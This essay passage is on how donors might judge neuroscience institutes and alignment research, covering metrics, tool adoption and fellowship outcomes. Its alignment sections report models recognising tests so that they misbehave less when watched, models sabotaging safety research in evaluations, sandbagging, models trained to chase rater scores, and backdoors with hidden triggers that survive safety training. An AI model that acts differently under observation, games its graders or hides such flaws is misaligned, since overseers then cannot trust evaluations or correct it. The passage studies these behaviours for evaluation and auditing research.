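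The two results conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Yan and Ni's matched comparison gives the average effect of moving, whatever the destination. If half of all movers go somewhere better and gain 10 per cent, and the other half go somewhere worse and lose 10 per cent, the average is zero even though surroundings matter a great deal. Chandra and Xu avoid this cancellation by scaling each move by the gap between the institutions.

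That can't be the whole explanation, because Yan and Ni also looked separately at moves to more prestigious universities and found no lasting gain. But they ranked universities by where professors move to, and a prestigious university need not have more productive scientists. They also subtracted each professor's earlier trend, which can hide a real gain. Suppose someone publishes 2, 3 and 4 papers in the three years before a move. If that trend continued, they would publish 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the next five years, an average of 7. A professor who publishes 7 a year after the move would therefore show no gain under this method. But without the move, output might have levelled off at 4, and the true gain would then be 3 papers a year.

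The two studies also looked at different people. Chandra and Xu studied life scientists, who depend on equipment and technicians. About four-fifths of their movers were under 40, and many were probably postdocs or newly independent. Yan and Ni studied only professors, who had already formed their habits and collaborations, and their sample included historians as well as chemists. Yan and Ni did find a small gain of about 6 per cent in medicine and health after five years.

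Both studies also depend on who decides to move. *The Mobility of Elite Life Scientists* followed 10,004 scientists and found that prolific ones were more likely to move, but that recent NIH funding made moving less likely. The funding effect could be stronger for a campus like Janelia, where recruits must give up outside grants. Its recruits may then include more people whose grants were about to run out, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the campus with the effect of a grant ending.

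Chandra and Xu's estimate is the more relevant of the two for a campus that recruits young life scientists. However, it is an average over hundreds of institutions, nearly all of them universities and hospitals, and not an estimate for Janelia.

### Institutes and universities

Chandra and Xu also ranked institutions by average output per researcher from 2015 to 2023, which allows a rough comparison between research institutes and universities.

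| Institution | Kind | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute | Institute | 2.40 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | University | 2.33 |
| Stanford | University | 1.86 |
| Salk Institute | Institute | 1.73 |
| Harvard | University | 1.64 |
| Janelia | Institute | 1.26 |
| Johns Hopkins | University | 0.79 |
| NIH's own laboratories | Institute | 0.69 |

Janelia ranked 21st in the United States, just behind the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and San Francisco. Both the institutes and the universities are spread over the whole range, so being an institute seems to matter much less than which institute it is.

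Germany is a useful second case because much of its research takes place in large publicly funded organisations outside the universities. In the same data, the Leibniz Association scored 0.88, the Max Planck Society 0.87 and the Helmholtz Association 0.84. Freiburg's university hospital scored higher, at 1.02. Heidelberg University and LMU Munich, two of the country's strongest universities, scored below all of these, since neither made the top 50 outside the United States, a list whose lowest score was 0.66. Even a consistent lead would not show that institutes make people more productive, because institutes can recruit established scientists and free them from most teaching.

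The ranking is probably unfair to Janelia. Chandra and Xu chose their fifteen journals to capture basic discoveries, and the list omits *Nature Methods*, where many new techniques appear, and *eLife*, which HHMI helped to found. The ranking counts a sensor or a fly line only through the paper that describes it, and it doesn't adjust for cost.

There is still a serious case for funding universities instead. They share the cost of research, they bring in students, and the best of them already have the colleagues who seem to make newcomers more productive. Chandra and Xu advise funders who want more discoveries to support scientists at the most productive institutions. A donor who only wanted highly cited papers might do better by paying people to work at MIT than by building a new institute that might not turn out like the Allen. A donor has little reason to build a campus unless they want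 work that universities do badly, such as long-term engineering and tools for general use.

### What a fair test of one campus would need

To compare a campus fairly with university laboratories, the donor should choose which laboratories to use before seeing any results. A campus might do better than laboratories with average NIH grants but worse than those of HHMI investigators or the best departments in the country.

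The comparison scientists should be people the campus wanted, such as runners-up for its jobs or people who turned down an offer. The selection committee had judged the second group good enough to hire, which answers most of Ricón's objection about hidden knowledge, though people who refuse a job may want different things from those who take it. Nintil recommends that funders deliberately add some randomness, which a campus could do by drawing lots among finalists its committee couldn't rank.

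A comparison should count the resources of a campus and of university laboratories in the same way. Rubin and O'Shea believe that a new Janelia group leader with two staff is equivalent to a university group of five, because shared facilities provide help. In 2019, 190 people worked in the group leaders' laboratories, on a campus with more than 350 scientists. Dividing Janelia's papers by its number of group leaders would leave out everyone else. It is better to divide each side's output by its total cost, including the campus's buildings and the universities' own contributions.

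Counting only papers would favour the universities, so the test should include tools and datasets, and outside experts should rate each one without knowing where it came from. Blind rating would be impossible for well-known tools, so the experts could instead estimate how long the field would have waited for an equivalent. The test should also run for at least ten years, given how long HHMI's investigators took to pull ahead.

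Even then, the sample would be small. Azoulay and colleagues had 69 investigators in their final analysis, while Janelia had 41 laboratories in 2019, so the margin of error would be about 30 per cent wider. The campus would have to raise its scientists' output of top papers by roughly 84 per cent before an evaluator could confidently distinguish the effect from chance. The comparison would probably miss a smaller effect, even one well worth paying for. For a single campus, a close study of its ten or twenty most used tools, with estimates from the people who were building rival tools, is likely to be more informative than any comparison of its scientists.

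## Why progress in alignment research is disputed

Asking the makers of rival tools how much time a campus saved them only works if everyone agrees on what the tools are for. Developers of calcium sensors may argue about whose is better, but they all want one that shows when a neuron fires. Alignment researchers, by contrast, can read the same paper and disagree about whether it is progress at all.

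People who dispute progress in alignment research may disagree about what an aligned AI system would be like, which research would help to build one, or whether success on today's models is evidence about much stronger ones. A donor needs to know which of these disagreements is causing a dispute, because experiments can't settle a disagreement about goals.

### What the goal is

Max Harms would train AI to be corrigible, meaning that it defers to human control and, for example, lets people shut it down. According to Wilbin, who introduces a podcast episode with Harms, this would be the AI's only objective, with no moral values alongside it. Harms favors this because he thinks an AI that wants to make the world good has reason to resist being switched off.

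In *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge asks whether developers should make AI obedient or give it values of its own. The answer can change how researchers judge an experiment. In Millidge's view, the results of an Anthropic study of deception by the company's model Claude show a failure of alignment only if Claude's written principles ruled out deception even in the most extreme circumstances, or if alignment means obeying instructions. If alignment means acting on the moral code that Anthropic trained into Claude, the training may have worked.

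Different parts of the field also tend to have different goals. According to *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, work on current kinds of models usually aims for AI that does what a person wants, while more theoretical work usually aims for AI that shares human values. Testing whether an AI does what a person wants would therefore be a poor way to judge much of the theoretical work.

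### Which research helps

Researchers who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what happens inside a trained model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now picks a practical task, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, and judges methods by how well they perform it. Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that fully understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on.

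The DeepMind team changed course partly because it had relied on a misleading measure. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team judged new versions by the error in reproducing the original activity from these components. The error fell, but nobody could say how useful that was while some error remained.

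The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from these components would handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifier mostly did not. However, the components helped researchers find unexpected things inside models, so the team kept the method but gave it a lower priority. A donor tracking only the error would have seen progress throughout.

### Whether today's success will last

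Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso expects current methods to be enough, since each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last and researchers can learn from their failures.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues that the problem is still unsolved. When Hubinger wrote this in late 2025, people could still read what a model had done and see whether anything was wrong, and the bad behaviour they had found was easy to recognise. Hubinger expects this to change once models do work too complex for people to check. Companies had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and such training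 might reward a model for seeking power.

Even a result on a current model can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved in 0 per cent of the company's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

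Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more confident that the improvement was real. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike credits training data aimed at the problem and thinks the model's recognition of tests played a fairly minor part. When training a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that had made the model more aware of tests, and the finished model was less aware of them and less misaligned. That is good evidence of progress, though the zero for Sonnet 4.5 was still wrong. Leike also accepts that researchers were working "on easy mode", because they could still understand what their models were doing.

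### Experiment, mathematics and argument

How well a donor can measure alignment research depends on how people can check its results. In an essay on using AI to automate this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three kinds of field. In the first, people can judge work by a single number. In the second, ordinary science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. In the third, conceptual fields such as philosophy, they can only think about the work and argue about it. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, but some is conceptual.

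If experiments can check a result, a donor can ask whether other laboratories reproduced it and whether its predictions came true. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work. Some of it produces a number, such as how often a model cheats on a programming task, but somebody still has to decide what the number means, as with the zero for Sonnet 4.5.

A mathematical proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real AI. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as *aN*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the size of the model. Canale proves that if the efforts for several such risks add together, extrapolating from small models will underestimate how fast the total effort grows in large ones.

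If the total effort is 100*N*<sup>0.5</sup> + *N*<sup>1.5</sup>, a model of size 1 needs 101 units and one of size 4 needs 208. Extending that trend to size 10,000 gives about 12,000 units, but the formula gives 1,010,000 because the effort needed for the second risk has overtaken the effort needed for the first. The proof supports Hubinger's caution only if real AI has a risk that grows like this. A donor can pay a referee to check a proof, but has to judge separately whether its assumptions are realistic. Counting theorems would not help with either task.

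Work that only argument can check has no comparable measure. Citations would show how many people found an argument worth discussing, and expert ratings would depend on which experts the donor asked. Carlsmith notes that some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement, so a donor should look at the individual ratings and the reasons for them.

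Some conceptual work becomes testable later. In 2018 Irving and others proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, to help people supervise AI on questions they can't easily answer alone. Canale reports that researchers have since tested debate with AI judges and found that stronger debaters made the judges only modestly more accurate. An institute can prepare for such tests by asking its theorists to write down what they expect future models to do.

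### The auditing game

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 4 August 2025, Marks (2025) argues that alignment research suffers from having no agreed measure of progress. People who design training algorithms know they are succeeding when their models earn higher rewards in standard tests. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, so newcomers are unsure what to work on and a few prominent people have a lot of influence over what everyone else does. It is also hard to tell which projects deserve more money. Often the only feedback is how well people receive the finished paper.

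Marks proposes an auditing game as a measure for alignment auditing, the part of the field that searches models for dangerous goals or habits. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. In one version, the flaw was a goal of doing whatever the automated raters used in training would score highly, which the model could state but did not.

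Anthropic has since built AI agents to act as the investigators. An agent can play the game many times with different sets of tools, so researchers can score each tool by how much it raises the agent's success rate.

For instance, an agent might find the flaw in 12 of 40 attempts with its usual tools and in 22 of 40 with a new tool added. Its success rate rises from 30 to 55 per cent, so the new tool scores 25 points, with a standard error of about 11. With 400 attempts of each kind, the standard error would fall to just over 3 points. But all 800 attempts would involve the same flaw, so they would provide little evidence about whether the tool could find a different one.

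According to Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, only one high-quality flawed model existed for open-ended audits at the time. This was a serious limitation, because Anthropic had to use the same model both to improve its agents and to test them. Marks estimates that the model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work to build, and that another might take 1.5 to 3 months. A researcher who knows the flaw can also spoil a test by hinting at it even slightly in the agent's instructions, because the flaw is easy to confirm once guessed.

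The tools may also work only on planted flaws. Marks suggests checking them against faults that people found in released models, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Researchers know what there is to find when they plant a flaw, but an auditor might discover a real flaw in a released model that nobody had reported, and the test would have no way to credit it.

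### Are bad metrics worse than none?

Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Marks's post that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. He argued that the biggest advances change which problems scientists think are important, so nobody can say beforehand what a new theory should solve. He doubts that anyone could have listed the puzzles in biology that evolution would explain until they had more or less invented the theory. On this view, it is healthy for newcomers to be unsure what to work on, because the field really is confusing.

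*Making progress bars for Alignment*, which announced a competition to design alignment tests, takes the opposite view, arguing that flawed targets seem better than none. The organisers took the flaws seriously enough to invite some entrants to build models that would score highly on a safety test without having the values the test was supposed to detect.

Marks agreed with Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that this was no argument against a particular metric. Marks had proposed a metric for auditing and wanted critics to say what was wrong with it. Marks also thinks researchers can best prove an insight by solving a problem nobody else can. The physicists of 1945 did this by making a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

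Ngo's examples are a good reason not to judge all alignment research by one number, but a weaker objection to comparing tools built for the same job. Other comments raise stronger objections to the auditing game itself. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the test models are too unlike the AI systems that could do the most harm. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can learn a lot just by watching how they behave in different situations. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on those more dangerous systems.

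Fabien Roger expects a method to find a given flaw almost every time or almost never. If so, an average can be misleading. Suppose one tool raises the success rate by 10 points on each of ten flaws, and another raises it from 0 to 100 per cent on one flaw and does nothing for the other nine. Both raise the average by 10 points, but only the second makes a previously undetectable flaw easy to find. Marks takes the continuous score more seriously than Roger does. Publishing results for each flaw would let readers decide for themselves.

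### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

Researchers often measure a model's safety with a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. A model may score well just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test many safety benchmarks for this problem. Its title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

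They reduced the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability to a single score for each model, using the weighted combination that best separated the models. This score captured 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and results on each safety benchmark. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to look safer.

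| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round safety training | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
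| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general ability. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. If scores on TruthfulQA rise whenever companies build stronger models, a campus that raises them may only be making the improvement happen sooner.

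The choice of formula can create the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and its confidence is always 90 per cent, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and its confidence is always 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the first is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

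A high correlation doesn't show that a particular safety method is worthless, since researchers can apply the method to one model and measure the change. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. But they go too far in concluding that alignment theory is counterproductive. They accept that the benchmarks miss the unusual cases that theorists worry about, which is a fault in the benchmarks.

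Newer work supports the warning but makes it harder to sort benchmarks into good and bad. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Models' general knowledge correlated at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they recognised, but at 0.71 with their average success on harmless and unsafe records. The same benchmark can therefore track ability or not, depending on which result people report.

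R-Judge's official score has another weakness. A program that calls every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, rates an agent as safer the less of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. The safest model by this measure, Llama-3.1-8B, was also among the weakest on a test of graduate-level science.

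Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable these comparisons are with few models. Two of the safety measures seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 models, but even with that many, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction. Their correlations near 0.8 are too large to dismiss as chance, and the one for TAP is borderline.

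Safety benchmarks may not measure a single quality, even after the effect of ability is removed. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the measures that Ren and colleagues had found less closely tied to ability. Many had very low correlations with one another, and only the three that tested resistance to attacks clearly agreed. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) instead found that alignment behaviours form a general factor, much as abilities do. Part of the difference may come from comparing benchmarks by different makers, whose tasks and scoring rules vary. For now, a donor would be unwise to treat a good score on one safety benchmark as evidence about the others.

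Better benchmark design can solve some of these problems. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the facts rather than for honesty, which means saying what one believes. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites a later benchmark, MASK, on which more capable models were not more honest.

Canale suggests measuring how much training it takes to bring each fault below a fixed level. In tests on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the amount needed hardly changed with model size for false answers. It grew as *N*<sup>0.48</sup> for risky stated preferences, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger needed about nine times as much training. The trend for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. Canale draws no conclusions about the most advanced models.

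### Is there an equivalent of a brighter sensor?

Neuroscientists also disagree about theory, and Carlsmith thinks their limited access to the brain makes progress harder. But they can agree that one calcium sensor is brighter than another without agreeing on how a brain produces behaviour, because they can add calcium and measure the light. When Yamada and Mikoshiba compared GCaMP3 with other calcium sensors in slices of mouse brain, the result was useful to people with different theories.

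People can check a few of alignment research's outputs. For example, they can test whether an auditing tool helps an investigator find a planted flaw. Canale trained models to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, then tried to remove the habit. Removing it took only 128 to 256 training examples when the trigger was known. When the trigger was unknown, the habit survived ordinary safety training in four of the five model sizes. Someone who thinks such research is pointless could still repeat the experiment and get the same result.

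Leike gives another example, from research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers compare the supervisor's score with the score the stronger model gets after training on correct answers, then measure how much of that gap the model recovers when it trains on the supervisor's answers instead. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right and the stronger model gets 80 per cent with correct answers and 75 per cent with the supervisor's, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Calculating this share requires the correct answers, so researchers have to use questions that people can already check and assume that the method will also work on harder ones.

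The sensor work differs mainly in that it didn't need that assumption. Yamada and Mikoshiba tested sensors in the kind of cell where laboratories would use them, while alignment researchers want tools for models that don't exist yet. Sonnet 4.5 could also apparently recognise a test, which a neuron can't do. A researcher who thinks the hard part of alignment has yet to begin can accept all these results and still doubt that they show much progress.

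Even so, Hubinger, who holds roughly that view, wants more work on deliberately flawed models. If people can no longer tell by inspection whether a new model is aligned, Hubinger expects the best evidence about a training method to come from trying it on such models first. The strength of that evidence will depend on how closely the planted flaws resemble accidental ones.

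## Which measures suit an alignment research institute

Alignment researchers publish papers, release software, test models and change jobs, so a donor could judge an alignment institute by the same counts used for Janelia. These counts mostly measure whether other people use the institute's work. Researchers disagree about whether that use makes AI safer, so the donor also needs measures that people on both sides would accept, such as forecasts recorded in advance.

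### Citations in a field of blog posts

One argument on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with money and careers, is that citations are a good proxy for a paper's impact because they are easy to count and show how much other researchers engaged with it. That engagement is probably most of the paper's influence if nobody has taken it to the people who make decisions about AI. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski proposed comparing organisations by figures such as papers, citations and funding. The proposal raised no money on Manifund, a website where donors publicly choose projects to fund.

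A citation database can miss much of the field's work because many researchers publish on forums. Marks's auditing game and Ngo's objection to it both appeared on the Alignment Forum. *What Holds AI Safety Together?*, a study of co-authorship, considered adding citations but found no sensible way to do it for a mixture of posts and preprints.

A donor could start from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its compilers processed every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics, so inclusion shows that they noticed the work but doesn't establish its quality.

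Another objection is that a small field may mostly cite itself. The best evidence on this is about co-authorship rather than citations. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a single field.

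That figure probably overstates the separation. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, just over half had worked on both topics, and the published percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded links to these people. The figure also covers only separation from ethics, not from the rest of machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, far more than an isolated field could produce.

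A donor can check the reach of an institute's papers by sorting their citations according to who wrote the citing work. Suppose a paper has 80 citations, of which 15 come from the institute's staff and 25 from former staff or recent co-authors. The other 40 are better evidence of reach.

Reach can itself be controversial. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that the number of arXiv papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had become standard practice in building AI. People who think RLHF made models safer will see this as one of the field's great successes, but those who think it mainly made models easier to sell could count the same papers against the field.

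### Who uses TransformerLens

TransformerLens, created by Neel Nanda, is a free library for studying the inside of language models. Researchers use it to record the activity in each part of a model as it processes text, and to change or remove some of that activity and see how this affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, calls it a key practical tool for such experiments.

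DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) gives 19,350 weekly downloads of the library at the end of April. The projects that rely on the library are better evidence. A supporter commenting on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* counted over 500 public code repositories that use it, including some from Meta's research division and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

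The library has also passed part of the durability test, because its development has continued through two handovers. By 2025, Nanda had stopped working on it and Bryce Meyer was running the project. Meyer then stepped back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over in February 2026. Two months later, Larson announced the project's biggest release (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). DepScope's automatic health score gives the library 0 out of 15 for community, which is hard to reconcile with the handovers and the many contributors Larson thanks.

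The library's funding has been less secure. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months' work and $3,000 for a colleague, and estimated that $30,000 would pay for the library's management through the rest of the year. An institute with a budget in the millions could have kept the library going for a small share of that budget, which might have done more for the field than writing a rival library.

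*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that is close to a rival to TransformerLens. Older versions of TransformerLens used a hand-written copy of each type of model, which took a lot of work and could give slightly different numbers from the original. Dumas's library puts a common interface around the original model. TransformerLens 3.0 now does much the same and supports 48 types of model. Meyer already had a working prototype when asking for money in 2025, so users would probably have had a solution fairly soon even if one of the projects had stopped, which limits the credit due to either.

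### Who uses Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a toolkit for setting up, running and scoring tests of AI models, in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, over 240 people have contributed to it, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

The automatic download counts for Inspect are almost useless. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page lists 115.5 million total downloads and 3.7 million in the latest 30 days, both including automated traffic. Its breakdown by version implies about 24 million in a quarter, an average of 8 million a month, so the latest month was less than half the average. Inspect is unlikely to have lost half its users, so the fall probably comes from automated traffic.

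In 2025 the Ecosyste.ms page *inspect-ai* listed no dependents for Inspect, although Inspect Evals needs Inspect to run. PyPI also lists several other packages for use with Inspect under the account of Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The zero is therefore plainly wrong, though Allaire's own packages would not count as reuse.

Statements from users are much more informative. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built a cloud platform on it. Apollo Research already had its own framework, but switched after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". This is a rare direct estimate of what would have happened without Inspect, made by people who already had an alternative. It suggests that Inspect saved Apollo months of engineering, but not that Apollo's research would have been impossible without it.

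Apollo also had reasons for adopting Inspect that might not last. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* praises the developers for often answering complex questions within minutes or hours, and for adding many features by the next morning. According to Ecosyste.ms, 155 people had proposed changes to the code by 2025, but two people, one apparently using two accounts, had proposed 1,000 of the 1,613 changes. One is Allaire, whom AISI now describes as a founder at Meridian Labs. If Inspect still worked as well without either of them, that would be stronger evidence of durability than the number of contributors.

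Inspect Evals is still active, with version 0.30.0 dated 23 November in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). But having important users doesn't guarantee funding. METR, AISI, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all use the collection, yet its managers had to ask for $50,000 to cover a funding gap, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*.

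None of this shows how much Inspect has contributed to alignment. Its ready-made tests cover coding, reasoning and general knowledge as well as behaviour, so a company could use them to build a more capable model. An evaluator would have to ask each user which tests they ran and what they did with the results.

### Adoption by AI developers

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. A donor can search system cards for an institute's methods, but a mention is much weaker evidence than a decision that changed because of the method.

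AI companies' system cards often mention outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card has sections on tests by AISI, CAISI and Irregular, a security company, and on Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). An early 2026 system card from Anthropic has sections on testing by AISI and Apollo. Outside testing is better evidence of use than a citation, because the company has to give the testers access and staff time.

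It is harder to find out what difference the tests made. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and reported that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment". That agreement is useful, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if METR had disagreed. Anthropic did raise its assessment of alignment risk for this model from very low to low, and attributed the change to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

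A company can also run an institute's tests and learn little from them. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found low rates of misbehaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo warned these rates did not provide "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI still released the model, and a donor who only counted how many product launches used Apollo's tests would record this one as a success despite the warning.

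In April 2026 AISI published a method that deals with part of this problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give a model the role of research assistant inside an AI company and check whether it sabotages safety research. They also measure whether the model can tell such a test from real use, which helps readers judge how far to trust a good result. They tried the method on four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, but their own trials don't count as reuse.

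OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff start using it. If an institute's method became part of a process like that, and a company confirmed that a bad result had delayed a model, that would be the best evidence of adoption a donor could hope for. Holding back a model for other reasons would not count. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but it gave the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason, so the decision can't be credited to an alignment method.

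A donor should be careful about rewarding mentions in system cards. AI companies decide who gets early access to their models, and an institute whose funding depended on that access would have a reason to avoid annoying them.

### What MATS alumni do next

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. It surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and received 123 replies. Combining its results for nine cohorts gives these rates for 106 people.

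| Outcome reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Published something after MATS | 64% |
| Affiliated with an AI safety organisation | 95% |
| Affiliated with a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced AI | 81% |

The last two rates add up to far more than 100 per cent, so at least 81 of the 106 people must be in both groups. Some overlap is reasonable, since the large developers have safety teams. But all 18 people in the most recent cohort count as working at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. The written summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more. A donor should ask MATS how it sorted the employers before relying on either figure.

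The summary of what alumni gained has a similar problem. It describes professional connections and a stronger CV as the main benefits, ahead of skills, but increased skill has the highest count at 32 people, followed by a stronger CV at 30 and connections at 24.

MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and an earlier report suggests how large this bias could be. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 people who stayed on for extra months of research. By December 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, which matches the combined share doing independent research (33 per cent), studying for PhDs (22 per cent) and working at technical safety organisations (6 per cent). Another 17 per cent had not found a job. Only four people from this cohort appear in the 2025 results, and all four had published and had worked at both a safety organisation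 and a frontier lab. Others in the cohort may have found such jobs by then, but we can't estimate how many from four volunteers.

Researchers also disagree about whether a job at an AI company is a success. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an earlier survey that reached 46 per cent of alumni from the first four programmes. Three alumni reported working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at Anthropic, and one of these two described the job as "alignment and pretraining". Someone who thinks a careful company should be among the leaders might welcome both appointments, but a person who sees faster progress as the main danger would conclude that the donor had paid to train people for harmful work.

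An evaluator can avoid taking sides by recording what kind of work people do as well as who employs them, as Silva and colleagues did at UCSF. If 12 of the 30 people who leave an institute go to AI companies, the report might list seven in safety research, three in building more capable models and two in jobs that combine both.

### A comparison group for alignment researchers

Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of alignment researchers like the one for HHMI investigators. MATS's records could provide one. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. Around 600 reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked their applicants, offered places to about 120 and put lower-ranked applicants on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked people each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked people on that mentor's waiting list.

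If each group had 100 people and about half of them held research jobs a few years later, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be 14 percentage points. Combining three years of applicants would reduce it to about 8 points. Many people on the waiting list would join similar programmes, so the comparison would show how much better MATS was than their next option, which is close to what a donor wants to know. MATS would have to survey both groups, because its present survey covers only alumni.

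MATS also scored applicants for empirical research by a formula, and those with the highest scores went on to the last stage. Comparing people just above and below that cut-off would be less useful, because passing it only let them apply to mentors. If 5 per cent of those just above the cut-off won a place, a programme that raised participants' chances of a research job by 20 percentage points would raise the group's average by only one point.

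A research institute that hires five people a year could not make either comparison. It could instead ask rival developers for the kind of estimate Apollo gave when it explained its switch to Inspect.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

A prize needs a definition of success. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, an early forum post, asked why AI safety had no large public prize like those for building a reusable spaceship, and concluded that nobody was close to being able to write the rules. Forecasting requires less agreement, because people only have to agree on how they will tell whether an event has happened and can still disagree about whether it would be progress.

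*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applies this to 18 proposals for AI safety work that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. Its author works for FutureSearch, which makes the AI forecasting tool used. For each project, the tool estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a documented action that took substantial resources and was based on the project's new work. Passing citations did not count. The tool made one estimate assuming the donor gave nothing and another assuming the donor gave the full amount requested.

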